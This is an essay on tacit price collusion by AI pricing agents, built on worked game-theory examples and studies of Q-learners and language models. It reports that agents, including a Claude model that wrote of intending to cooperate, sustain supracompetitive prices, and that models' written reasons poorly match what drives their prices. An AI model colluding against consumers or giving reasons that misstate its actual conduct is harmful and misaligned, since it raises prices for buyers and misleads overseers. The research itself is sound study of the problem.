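# Tacit collusion and other collective behaviour among AI agents: individual and group-level explanations

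## What tacit collusion is and what explaining it at two levels means

Tacit collusion occurs when rival sellers keep their prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. Economists have long studied it, and interest has revived as sellers increasingly leave pricing to software. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

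Suppose two sellers of similar products each use a pricing agent, a program that sets a price every period and then observes how the market responded. The agents exchange no messages and have no instruction to cooperate, yet both prices settle well above the competitive level and stay there. The explanation might lie in each agent taken separately, in the way the two agents learned together, or in some fact about the pair that no description of either agent contains. The same possibilities arise whenever a group of AI agents does something that no member was told to do, as when a population of language models settles on an opinion that its members would reject alone.

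Something like the two-seller case may already happen in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that in German local markets with two petrol stations, margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of markets run by language models, reports that margins did not rise when only one of the two stations adopted it. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so most of the detailed evidence comes from simulated markets.

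### A market with two sellers

A small market makes the arithmetic easy. Two sellers have zero costs, and each sells this many units per period:

10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

A seller who raises its price by 1 loses two units, but only one if the rival raises its price too.

Write p for a seller's own price and r for its rival's. The seller's profit is p(10 − 2p + r). Hold r fixed and ask which p earns the most: the derivative, 10 − 4p + r, is zero at p = (10 + r)/4. If both sellers do this at once, the two prices are equal and p = (10 + p)/4, which gives p = 3.33. Each seller then earns 22.2. That is the competitive price, or in the language of game theory the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game: neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. (It sits above cost because the products differ a little. With identical products and equal costs,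 competition would push the price all the way down to cost.)

If one owner sold both products at a common price p, each product would sell 10 − p units and earn p(10 − p). Profit peaks at 25 per product when p = 5, the joint-monopoly price. Two independent sellers who both charge 5 share the monopolist's profit, although either could earn more for a period by undercutting the other.

Profit gain measures how far a market has moved from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level:

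profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. If both sellers charge 4, each earns 24, and the gain is 1.8/2.8, or 0.64.

Some researchers compute the same kind of index from prices instead. On that scale a common price of 4 scores only 0.4, because profit hardly changes as the price nears its monopoly level. This is an easy way to misread the literature. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of learning agents and report an average price index of 0.668; the experiment that they replicated is known for a profit gain of 85%. Those numbers look further apart than they are. In the two-seller market above, a price index of 0.668 corresponds to a profit gain of 0.89. (Their market uses a different demand formula,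 so the conversion there is not exactly the same.)

### High prices and the conduct behind them

A supracompetitive price is any price above the one-shot competitive equilibrium, whether it results from a cartel, a badly estimated demand curve, or something else.

Explicit collusion, such as a cartel, involves an agreement. In the *Topkins* case, which *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to implement the agreement. Tacit collusion involves no agreement. Under the OECD's definition, each seller independently works out its own profit-maximising strategy while recognising that its profits and its rivals' depend on one another. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies collusion among language-model agents as explicit if they message each other privately and tacit if they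 use only public market information. Antitrust law generally applies to agreements, so autonomous algorithms that never communicate can usually keep prices high without breaking the law.

A high price by itself does not prove much, according to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which reports the experiment behind most of the later debate. They follow the economist Joseph Harrington, for whom collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. As a caution, they cite an earlier simulation in which learning algorithms restricted output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger for algorithms that ignored the future and had no memory of past play. Since an agent with no memory cannot punish anyone, those algorithms seem to have failed to learn what was in their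 own interest.

Other researchers put less weight on the scheme. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) acknowledges that many economists treat threats as a requirement for collusion, but points to learning algorithms that reach high prices while retaining too little information to encode a threat. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for supracompetitive prices however they arise, while granting that the two should not be conflated. The argument for that usage is that the price, not the strategy behind it, harms consumers. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but it loses the distinction most needed to explain why the price is high, because calling a price "supracompetitive" does not imply, as "tacit collusion" does, that the rivals' conduct keeps it high.

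### How the pricing agents work

Two kinds of agent account for most of the experiments. The older kind uses Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can tell apart and a column for each price it may charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit the agent will earn, now and later, if it charges that price in that situation and chooses well afterwards. In the experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the situation is just the pair of prices from the previous period, so 15 permitted prices give 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

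After each period the agent revises one cell, the one for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, which sets how much later profit counts. Take α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose both sellers charge 4, so that the profit is 24, and suppose the cell held 400 and the best entry in the next row is 420. The new estimate is 0.85 × 400 + 0.15 × (24 + 0.95 × 420), or about 403. (Earning 24 in every period forever would be worth 480, so this estimate has a long way to go.)

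Most of the time the agent charges whichever price has the highest estimate in the current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random, because it can't correct its estimate for a price it never tries. The rate of these random choices falls toward zero as training goes on. Training takes on the order of hundreds of thousands of periods because each period updates only one cell.

The agent doesn't know the demand formula, and its table represents the rival only by the price the rival set last period. The rival is also revising its own table, so each agent is estimating profits in a market that keeps changing. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will, under known conditions, eventually find the best policy. There is no such guarantee when two Q-learners face each other, so Calvano and colleagues could only run the pairs and check the results afterwards. Prices typically ended somewhat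 below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one.

The newer kind of agent uses a language model to set the price. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the model receives a text prompt every period. The prompt contains a goal (maximise the user's long-run profit), the product's cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of data on both sellers' prices and the model's own sales and profits. It also includes notes that the model wrote in the previous period. The model then outputs its reasoning, new plans and insights for its next turn, and a price. Separate calls to the model share no memory, so only the notes and the price history connect one period to the next. The prompt does not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor is a program.

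Pairs of these agents reached supracompetitive prices within 300 periods. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected prices considerably. A prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices than one that mentioned that undercutting sells more units. The main runs used GPT-4, a model from 2023, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the result also holds for GPT-5.2. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) identifies this sensitivity to plain-language instructions as a difference between language-model agents and Q-learners, which have no instructions to reword.

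Q-learners and language models also differ in their initial information, and this difference bears more directly on explanation. A Q-learner starts with an arbitrary table, so practically all its information about its rival comes from their shared history. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of human text, some of it presumably about price wars. Fish and colleagues leave open what in that training makes the models try to avoid price wars. An account based only on what each agent brings to the market can therefore explain very little about Q-learners' behaviour, but possibly quite a lot about that of language models.

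### Three meanings of "individual-level"

Someone who claims that the individual agents explain the high price could be claiming any of these:

- The price follows from what each agent does in an **isolated test**, a measurement with no other agents and no history of interaction. One might ask for an opening price, or let the agent run a monopoly. (Fish and colleagues used a monopoly test to choose their model.)
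- The price follows from an agent's **response rule**, the rule by which it turns what it observes of others, and what it remembers, into an action.
- The price follows from **all the response rules together with the interaction structure**: who meets whom, who sees what, and in what order the agents act.

These claims are far apart in strength, as two very simple agents show. A "matcher" opens at 5 and afterwards charges whatever its rival charged last period. A "responder" also opens at 5, and afterwards charges the price that would earn the most if the rival repeated its last one, (10 + r)/4. In an isolated test that asks for an opening price, they are indistinguishable. In the two-seller market they are not:

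| Period | Two matchers (both prices) | Two responders (both prices) | Matcher and responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.75 | 5 and 3.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.44 | 3.75 and 3.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.36 | 3.75 and 3.44 |
| Eventually | 5 | 3.33 | 3.33 and 3.33 |

Two matchers hold the monopoly price forever, while two responders end up at the competitive price. Matchers and responders had the same result in the isolated test, so nothing it recorded can explain why the two pairs' prices differ. Knowing one agent's response rule isn't enough either, because the same matcher ends at a price of 5 with one partner and 3.33 with another.

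Even when every seller's rule is known, the outcome can depend on the order in which they move. For example, two sellers might each match the other's current price, with one starting at the monopoly price of 5 and the other at the competitive price of 3.33. If both revise their prices at the same moment, they swap prices forever. If they take turns and the seller at 5 moves first, it drops to 3.33 and both stay there. If the seller at 3.33 moves first, it rises to 5 and both stay there.

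Nothing mysterious is left over, though. Given the rules, the opening prices and the order of moves, anyone with a pencil can work out every price. So the high price fails to reduce to isolated tests and still reduces to the rules plus the structure. (I-am-not-making-this-up levels of realism are not on offer here: the matcher is a toy, and whether trained agents resemble it is a matter for experiment.)

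Once a Q-learner stops training, its finished table is a response rule by which the agent looks up the row for its current state and charges the price rated best there. The program that filled in the table is also a response rule, if the table is counted as part of its memory. The finished table was shaped by the particular partner the agent trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make this point when they distinguish a strategy that an agent carries with it from a convention that exists only within the pair. The table belongs to one agent, so it is correct to call it an individual-level fact, but also rather misleading because its contents depend on that partner.

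### Reduction and emergence

Reduction means explaining a group-level fact entirely by facts about the members and how they interact. The interactions are easy to overlook, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi complains in a notebook page titled *Emergent Properties*. He argues that sane reductionists have never denied that things interact, and that if only the parts' own properties counted, even pressure and volume would be emergent. The claim that a price is irreducible is therefore interesting only if it means that the members and their interactions together can't fully explain the price.

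Weak emergence is compatible with reduction in this sense. A group-level outcome is weakly emergent if it follows from the members' rules but can be found only by working through their interaction. The definition comes from the philosopher Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997), whose main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. One starting pattern of five cells spreads across the grid, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run it.

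By this standard the two responders are not even weakly emergent. The gap between their price and 3.33 shrinks to a quarter of its size each period, so a line of algebra gives the end point without any simulation. Pairs of Q-learners are a better candidate, since Calvano and colleagues judged an analytical solution infeasible. But Bedau's condition is that no shortcut exists, not just that nobody has found one, and shortcuts are sometimes found. *Learning to Charge More*, for example, derives an explicit bound on the probability that Q-learning firms lock in high prices permanently. For now, it seems safe enough to call the exact price that a given pair reaches weakly emergent. It seems less certain that the label fits the general fact that such pairs can get stuck at high prices.

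*Strengthening Weak Emergence* addresses a standing objection that weak emergence describes only the limits of what people can work out. Bedau disagrees, arguing that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. For prices, it makes little difference who is right, because either way the outcome follows from the members' rules.

Strong emergence is the radical claim that some group-level facts would not follow even from complete knowledge of the members and their interaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the idea to C. D. Broad, who in 1925 asked whether the properties of a whole could be deduced from complete knowledge of its parts "in isolation or in other wholes". Broad's test therefore allows us to observe a matcher with other partners, which would reveal its response rule. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*,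 thinks that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, and that economic facts are not strongly emergent except perhaps by way of consciousness. The claim is even harder to defend for a simulated market, because anyone who reruns the code with the same random numbers gets the same prices. Opponents of reduction have better arguments, which concern what a good explanation has to contain.

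(The vocabulary is not uniform. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected given the lower-level rules, while Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, uses "Weak" for whatever is compatible with everything being physical. A paper that announces "emergent collusion" has not yet committed itself to much.)

### Composition, explanation and prediction

Much of the disagreement about levels comes from not separating the questions of what a group is made of, what explains its behaviour and what predicts it.

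A simulated market consists of two programs, a demand formula and a schedule, but the programs aren't necessarily the best explanation of the price. A tornado consists of air, water and dust, yet meteorologists understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. Bedau similarly concedes that a step-by-step derivation of his own simulations can contain so much accidental detail that it hides a simpler pattern, one that holds across systems with quite different parts. High prices might follow such a pattern, since matchers, Q-learners and language models have almost nothing in common internally, and pairs of each kind can keep prices up.

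Predicting a price is also different from explaining it. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakens as the number of competitors rises, so counting the sellers helps predict prices without showing how the sellers collude. Conversely, an engineer with the complete source code of two Q-learners has everything that determines the price, but may still have to run them for several hundred thousand periods to find out what it is.

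There are four views on how to explain the high price. On the incentive view, each agent keeps its price high because its rival's response would make a cut unprofitable. On the learning view, prices end up high because the agents adapt at the same time and each distorts what the other learns, whether or not a cut would be profitable. Defenders of group-level explanation hold that some outcomes belong to the group and can't be fully explained by an account of its members. Pluralists hold that no level is right in general, and that the choice between agents and group depends on what one wants to explain, predict or change.

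## The view that collusion follows from each agent's incentives

The incentive view applies methodological individualism, an old doctrine about human societies, to pricing agents. The doctrine holds that explaining a social phenomenon means showing how it results from what individuals do and why each of them does it. By this standard, we have explained two sellers' high prices only when we can see why neither seller cuts its price.

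### The case for starting with individuals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* credits the doctrine to the sociologist Max Weber, who set it out in *Economy and Society* (1922). He thought that only individual people act for reasons we can understand, so an account that stops at the collective doesn't explain why anything happened. He still accepted ordinary talk of states and companies making plans. The economist Friedrich Hayek took up Weber's argument, which the encyclopedia illustrates with the price of wheat. The price may correlate reliably with the date of the first frost, but the correlation makes sense only once we know that an early frost shrinks the harvest, so farmers compete less to sell and buyers compete more to buy.

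The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins gave the doctrine its best-known formulation, which Lukes (1968) quotes at length and then attacks in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*. Watkins allowed "half-way" explanations, which account for one large-scale fact by another, such as inflation by full employment. A "rock-bottom" explanation has to deduce the large-scale fact from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals. These individuals may be anonymous and typical, so a model of a representative seller is enough. Because Watkins included inter-relations, he would accept an explanation of a price by the agents' response rules and the interaction structure, even if the price did not follow from tests of each agent in isolation.

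Jon Elster's argument is probably the strongest. *Methodological Individualism* (Ylikoski 2017) quotes his definition of the doctrine, which holds that individuals and their properties, goals, beliefs and actions are in principle enough to explain all social phenomena. Elster objected to the Marxist habit of explaining events by the interests of a class. For example, Marxists held that capitalists maintain a pool of unemployed workers because it keeps wages low. To do that, each capitalist would have to stop hiring while another worker would still bring in more than he cost. The capitalist would bear that loss alone, and most of the benefit of low wages would go to his rivals, so the shared interest gives no single capitalist a reason to act on it.

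Nearly the same argument applies to two sellers. High prices benefit both, but each could earn more for a period by undercutting the other. The shared benefit therefore doesn't explain why prices stay high unless we can also explain why neither seller undercuts.

Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory*, adds that an explanation in terms of a social system's parts is more useful to people who want to change the system's behaviour, because they usually have to act on those parts. He also expects such an explanation to be more stable than a correlation between surface features, because the system's behaviour results from the actions of its parts. He grants that a weather forecast based on nearby conditions an hour ago may beat one based on the movements of air masses, but this advantage disappears quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead. He considers an explanation deep enough if people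 can use it to decide how to intervene.

Weber's argument does not apply well to Q-learners. He reserved the word "action" for behaviour motivated by meaningful mental states, so apologising for a cough is an action but coughing is not. A Q-learner's table of profit estimates contains no reasons, so in Weber's terms its pricing is closer to mere behaviour than to action. Elster's argument requires less, since it works for anything that tends to do what is profitable. Language models, unlike Q-learners, write down reasons, and researchers can check whether those reasons are related to the price.

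Lukes thinks the whole doctrine faces a dilemma. Many descriptions of individuals presuppose institutions, as cashing a cheque presupposes banks. If individualists ban such descriptions, they rule out most good explanations in social science. If they allow them, he sees nothing left but "a futile linguistic purism", which lets us talk about the bank teller but not the bank. "Undercutting a rival" likewise presupposes a market. This is a fair objection to the more sweeping statements of the doctrine, but it doesn't refute Elster's argument, because even someone who talks freely about markets has to explain why a seller forgoes a profitable price cut.

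### Why a seller would not undercut

Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 5 and earn 25 each. If one seller keeps its price at 5, the other earns the most in a single period by charging (10 + 5)/4, or 3.75. It then sells 7.5 units and earns 28.1. Undercutting would therefore be more profitable if it had no effect on later periods.

Now suppose that both sellers follow this rule: charge 5 as long as both have always charged 5, and otherwise charge the competitive price of 3.33 forever. An undercutter earns 28.1 once and 22.2 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, staying at 5 is worth 25 + 25δ + 25δ² + …, which sums to 25/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 28.1 + 22.2δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

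δ ≥ (28.1 − 25)/(28.1 − 22.2), or about 0.53.

At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a seller earns 500 by keeping its price and about 450 by undercutting, in present value, so a seller that cares only about its own profit keeps its price.

The threat is credible because once both sellers charge 3.33, neither can gain by charging anything else. The punishment also doesn't have to last forever. Each period at 3.33 instead of 5 costs the undercutter 2.8, so at δ = 0.95, two periods are enough to outweigh the 3.1 it gained by undercutting.

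Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because it circulated among them before anyone published it. James Friedman proved one version in 1971. Take any outcome that the players could bring about and that pays each of them more than the one-shot equilibrium. If the game has no known end and the players are patient enough, they can sustain that outcome by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium, and it will be in each player's interest to carry out the threat. (A known last period can ruin this. Nobody can punish a cut in the last period, so both sellers cut then, which leaves no threat for the period before it, and so on back to the start.)

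A seller's patience, δ, depends partly on how often it reprices. If profit a year away counts for 95% as much as profit today, a seller that reprices every day has a δ of about 0.9999. Fast pricing software should therefore make collusion easier to sustain, if rivals notice price cuts and respond just as quickly.

Collusion should be harder with more sellers. In the simplest case, n sellers offer identical products and split a monopoly profit of M equally, so each earns M/n per period. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes all of M for one period, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Continuing to collude is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so collusion is stable when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

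### Q-learners that punish

The arguments so far concern what sellers could do if they chose their rules well. Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learners would find such rules by trial and error. Their two sellers offered slightly different products, each with a unit cost of 1. The competitive price was about 1.47, the monopoly price about 1.92, and the discount factor 0.95. The researchers ended a session once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate.

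Average profit gains were mostly between 70% and 90%. In the setting that gave 85% with two sellers, the gain was 64% with three and 56% with four. It also fell when the agents discounted the future more heavily. Both changes are in the direction the folk theorem suggests, but they match it only loosely. At δ = 0.95, even four sellers of identical products are well above their threshold of 0.75 and could in principle sustain the full monopoly price. The theory predicts a sharp change at the threshold, but the experiment found a gradual decline, so something besides the incentive to cheat must influence how close the agents get to monopoly profits.

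The more important test examined the behaviour that produced the prices. Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning in trained pairs and forced one agent to undercut the other for one period, then let both follow their own tables again. The rival cut its price in the next period. Both prices stayed low for a few periods, then gradually rose to about their earlier levels. In most sessions, the undercutter ended up worse off than if it had not cut its price.

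A temporary price war followed by a return to high prices is what one would expect from agents whose tables contain a punishment, though nobody had written one into them. Two of the "responders" described earlier, which always charge whatever would earn the most against the rival's last price, would also react to a cut with a cut, but they would then slide to the competitive price and stay there. Two matchers would swap the high and the low price forever.

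Later researchers have both extended and narrowed the result. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, recounts that Timo Klein found high profits when Q-learners take turns setting prices, and that others showed how simpler algorithms can exploit a Q-learner and bring prices down. Training is also slow, and a firm would presumably turn the software off if it had to price poorly for hundreds of thousands of periods before making money. As noted earlier, high prices also occur among agents that can't punish.

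### Language models and price wars

Fish and colleagues tested language models partly because these avoid the problem of slow training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their design in detail and repeats part of it with a cheaper model. Fish and colleagues used the same demand formula as Calvano and colleagues. For each of two prompts, they ran 21 pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 periods and measured prices over the last 50. They also varied the currency scale, in case the model treated a price of 2 differently from a price of 20.

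Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices, but the first, which stressed profit, brought profits closer to the monopoly level and led to some prices above the monopoly price. The second mentioned the benefit of undercutting and encouraged the agent to explore, including with aggressive prices. Agents with the first prompt already wrote that a lower price would sell more, so the second prompt's effect didn't come from teaching agents economics.

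Fish and colleagues looked for the incentive view's explanation in the agents' written plans by searching for sentences about price wars. Most of these sentences treated a price war as something to avoid, and they were more common under the first prompt, the one with higher prices. That is only a correlation, so they also ran an experiment in which they reset finished simulations to an earlier period, replaced the agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. The new prices were significantly higher than the original ones. In another test, text about undercutting led to lower prices.

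The experiment shows that the notes affect the price. It is weaker evidence that fear of a price war was the agent's reason in the original run. The notes are part of the next prompt, and we already knew that changing a prompt's wording changes the price.

Fish and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how each price depended on both sellers' previous prices. An agent's price rose and fell with its rival's previous price. It was also sticky, so any reaction faded gradually. Both effects were stronger under the first prompt. This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment but can occur without either. A responder in the two-seller market charges (10 + r)/4, so it lowers its price by 0.25 for every 1 that its rival cuts, and two responders end up at the competitive price. The regression alone therefore cannot distinguish a seller that punishes from one that competes. A forced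 price cut, like the one Calvano and colleagues used, is a better test because it can show whether prices recover.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below the competitive level. So the effect of the prompt's wording carried over to the different model better than the high prices did.

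Garra's later attempts to bring prices down are more informative about incentives. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but didn't remove the overcharge. Garra also deducted expected damages from the agents' profits. This followed a model by Joseph Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price, but fixed fines alone do not. The deductions brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts. This fits the individualist prediction that agents stop colluding when it is no longer profitable. It doesn't quite show that the agents had been considering future punishments, because any agent that drifts toward whatever has earned the most would also respond to the deductions.

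### Whether the written reasons explain the prices

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested how well the stated reasons of nine language models match their conduct. Each model set prices against a copy of itself for 300 periods and reasoned in writing before each price. A separate model read the reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as "the competitor's price affects my demand". Lee and Park then looked for causal links in the record of prices and profits, mainly by checking whether past values of one quantity helped to predict another. They scored the agreement between the claimed links and those found in the record from 0 to 1. They also compared the attitude each agent expressed, cooperative or competitive, with whether it priced above or below its rival's last price.

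Agreement between the stated and the observed links had no clear relation to how collusive a model was. The rank correlation was −0.30, with a p-value of 0.43. This is a weak test, since with nine models a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.7 to be significant. The individual cases are more instructive:

| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Agreement of stated and observed links |
|---|---|---|
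| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept prices almost at the monopoly level, and Llama-3.1 8B priced so low that it earned far less than competitive profit. Their stated reasons were about equally poor guides to which quantities moved their prices. But Sonnet's reasoning was a better guide to its attitude than any other model's, since it wrote that it intended to cooperate and priced accordingly.

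Part of that mismatch may come from the method. Two sellers that match each other's prices at the monopoly level charge 5 in every period. Each seller's price depends entirely on its rival's, but a statistical test on the record can't detect this because neither price changes. Prices also vary less as a pair gets closer to perfect collusion, which makes the dependence harder to detect. Lee and Park found only one link between sellers in a three-seller run where Sonnet had written about every rival. Sonnet may have ignored most of what it wrote about, or the rivals may have rarely done anything worth reacting to. Resetting the run and forcing a price cut would help show which explanation is right.

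The reasons a model writes down are useful clues for the incentive view. But they cannot explain its actions in the way Weber wanted reasons to, because a model may write sensibly about price wars while something else causes it to set the price it does.

### Too many equilibria

The main weakness of the incentive view comes from the folk theorem itself, which permits far too much. In the two-seller market, consider any common price p between 3.33 and 6.67, with a permanent return to 3.33 as the punishment. The best undercut earns (10 + p)²/8, and the earlier comparison becomes

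δ ≥ 9(3p − 10)/(3p + 70).

The threshold is 0.22 for a price of 4 and 0.53 for a price of 5. At δ = 0.95, the sellers can sustain any common price from 3.33 to about 6.48, including prices so high that both would gain by lowering them together. The competitive price is always sustainable too. Given the sellers' incentives, a price of 4 is stable once they reach it, and so are 4.5 and 5.

Siegieda shows how much this matters. Two Q-learners sell identical products at zero cost and take turns choosing from seven prices between 0 and 1. The monopoly price is 1/2. In the basic version, each agent remembers only its rival's last price. Siegieda ran 1,000 simulations with the same demand, learning rate and discount factor, changing only the random numbers. He then repeated the simulations with two pairs whose memories differed. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each pattern. A profit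 gain of zero means a profit equal to his competitive benchmark of 0.061 per period.

| Where prices settled | Approximate profit gain | Both remember one price | One remembers one price, the other none | One remembers one price, the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.13 | none | 74.2% | none |
| 1/3 | 0.78 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| 1/2 (monopoly) | 1 | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| 2/3 | 0.78 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
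| Repeated undercutting and resetting | 0.5 | 29.5% | none | 5.0% |

In the basic version, the average profit gain is about 0.75, but outcomes varied widely between pairs. Only a quarter of the pairs reached the monopoly price, and nearly a third never settled on a price. Prices of 1/3 and 2/3 are equally good for the sellers, but customers pay twice as much per unit at 2/3.

Incentives explain some of the pattern. Undercutting by one step raises a seller's profit for the period by 0.03 at a price of 1/3, by 0.10 at 1/2 and by 0.14 at 2/3. Among these three prices, those with a smaller gain from undercutting occur more often. The results for pairs with a forgetful member also make sense, because a seller without memory can't react to a cut, so its rival benefits from undercutting any price above 1/6, the lowest price that earns anything. But the gain from undercutting can't explain the whole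 pattern, since no pair in the basic version ended at 1/6, where no undercut is profitable. Incentives also can't explain why one run of the basic version reached 1/2 while another reached 1/3, because the incentives in the two runs were identical.

The individualist can reply that the agents' learning history selects the equilibrium. Siegieda's results support this. The pattern a run reached depended on the random prices that the agents tried early on, and it no longer changed after about halfway through the run, when the agents had practically stopped experimenting. Each trial price and table revision belongs to a particular agent, so the reply stays within what Watkins and Elster allowed.

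Language models have a further source of selection in their instructions. The two prompts of Fish and colleagues left the payoffs alone and still moved the price. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* describes another case, in which a model repeatedly rewrote the strategic advice that both sellers shared. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit came closer to its monopoly level. The advice came to include keeping a stable relative discount and avoiding ties, which is the sort of convention that helps two sellers to settle on one equilibrium among many. (The improvement rests on a single comparison with a p-value of 0.03, so it could be luck.)

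The reply about learning history saves individualism but weakens the incentive view. Incentives can explain why a pair stays at its price, but the choice of price depends on how the two agents happened to learn from each other. Saying that the early random prices decided the outcome also doesn't explain much yet. By Coleman's criterion, it would count as an explanation if somebody could say which early prices to change to move a run from 1/2 to 1/3. Siegieda leaves that as an open problem and suggests looking for the answer in the early stages of training.

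## The view that high prices come from agents learning at the same time

On the learning view, a seller may keep its price high because its data give it a wrong estimate of what a lower price would earn. The estimate is wrong because the rival was changing its own price while the seller gathered the data. This explanation doesn't require threats or patience, and it applies even to sellers that don't know they have a rival.

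### What a seller learns when both prices move together

In the two-seller market, a seller's sales are 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price). Suppose each seller sees only its own prices and sales, and both charge 4 in one period and 5 in the next. Each sells 6 units at 4 and 5 units at 5, so each estimates that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by one unit. Sales would have fallen by two if the rival's price had stayed fixed, but the rival's increase raised them by one. Each seller therefore estimates its sales as 10 − p, where p is its own price. Its estimated revenue, p(10 − p), is highest at p = 5, so it charges 5, the monopoly price, and sells the 5 units it expected.

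Now suppose the rival keeps its price at 5. The seller sells 7 units at 4 and 5 units at 5, fits the line 15 − 2p, and picks 3.75. If the rival then experiments while this seller stays at 3.75, the rival picks 3.44, and the two prices fall toward 3.33.

The program is the same in both cases and fits its data perfectly in both. Statisticians call the error in the first case omitted-variable bias: the seller credits its own price with an effect that partly belongs to a quantity it left out. The size of the error depends on how closely the prices move together. Let ρ be the amount by which the rival's price tends to rise when the seller's own price rises by 1. Each seller then estimates that a rise of 1 costs 2 − ρ units. On a straight demand line, the best price is the one at which sales equal that slope times the price. If both sellers charge p and each thinks p is best, then 10 − p = (2 −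 ρ)p, or

p = 10/(3 − ρ).

This gives the competitive price of 3.33 when ρ = 0, a price of 4 when ρ = 0.5, and the monopoly price of 5 when ρ = 1.

Testing this program in isolation would reveal no fault, because it finds the best price against any rival that keeps its price fixed. The high price still follows from the two sellers' response rules and how the sellers interact, so the learning view is as reductionist as the incentive view. The two views differ on whether either seller would lose by cutting its price.

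The example assumed that the prices move together, which seems unjustified if the sellers experiment independently. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show how the correlation can arise without being assumed. Their firms first charge independent random prices. Then, in every period, each firm fits a straight demand line to its own past prices and sales and charges the best price according to that line. Baek and colleagues argue that many firms price roughly like this. The random phase represents the price history a firm already has when it starts using the software.

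Suppose both sellers' early prices vary slightly and independently around 2. Each seller correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by two units, and raises its price toward (10 + 2)/4 = 3. Because both prices rise together, and by more than they varied before, each seller now underestimates how many sales it loses by raising its price. Each seller then raises its price again, which adds more joint movement to the data.

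Baek and colleagues prove that two such sellers, starting around the same price below the competitive level, end at the monopoly price. If they start between the competitive and monopoly prices, they end where they started. The formula above helps explain this, since every price between 3.33 and 5 is a resting point for some ρ between 0 and 1, but 2 is not. The sellers reach these exact end points only if their early prices barely vary and the run is very long.

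Even if the starting prices differ, prices end up above the competitive level whenever the best replies to the starting averages would move both sellers in the same direction. With averages of 2 and 2.5, the best replies are 3.13 and 3, so both sellers move up. With averages of 2 and 4, the best replies are 3.5 and 3, so one seller moves up and the other down, and prices above the competitive level are no longer guaranteed. For two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible starting points meet the condition. The proofs assume linear demand and long horizons, but simulations of the Greater Boston rental market, with varied apartments and non-linear demand, also produced high rents fairly quickly.

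This mechanism depends on firms stopping, or nearly stopping, their experiments with prices. Baek and colleagues note that in two other recent studies, where firms keep varying their prices independently in every period, prices become competitive unless something else links the firms. The continued independent variation gradually corrects the estimate.

### Trial and error without a demand curve

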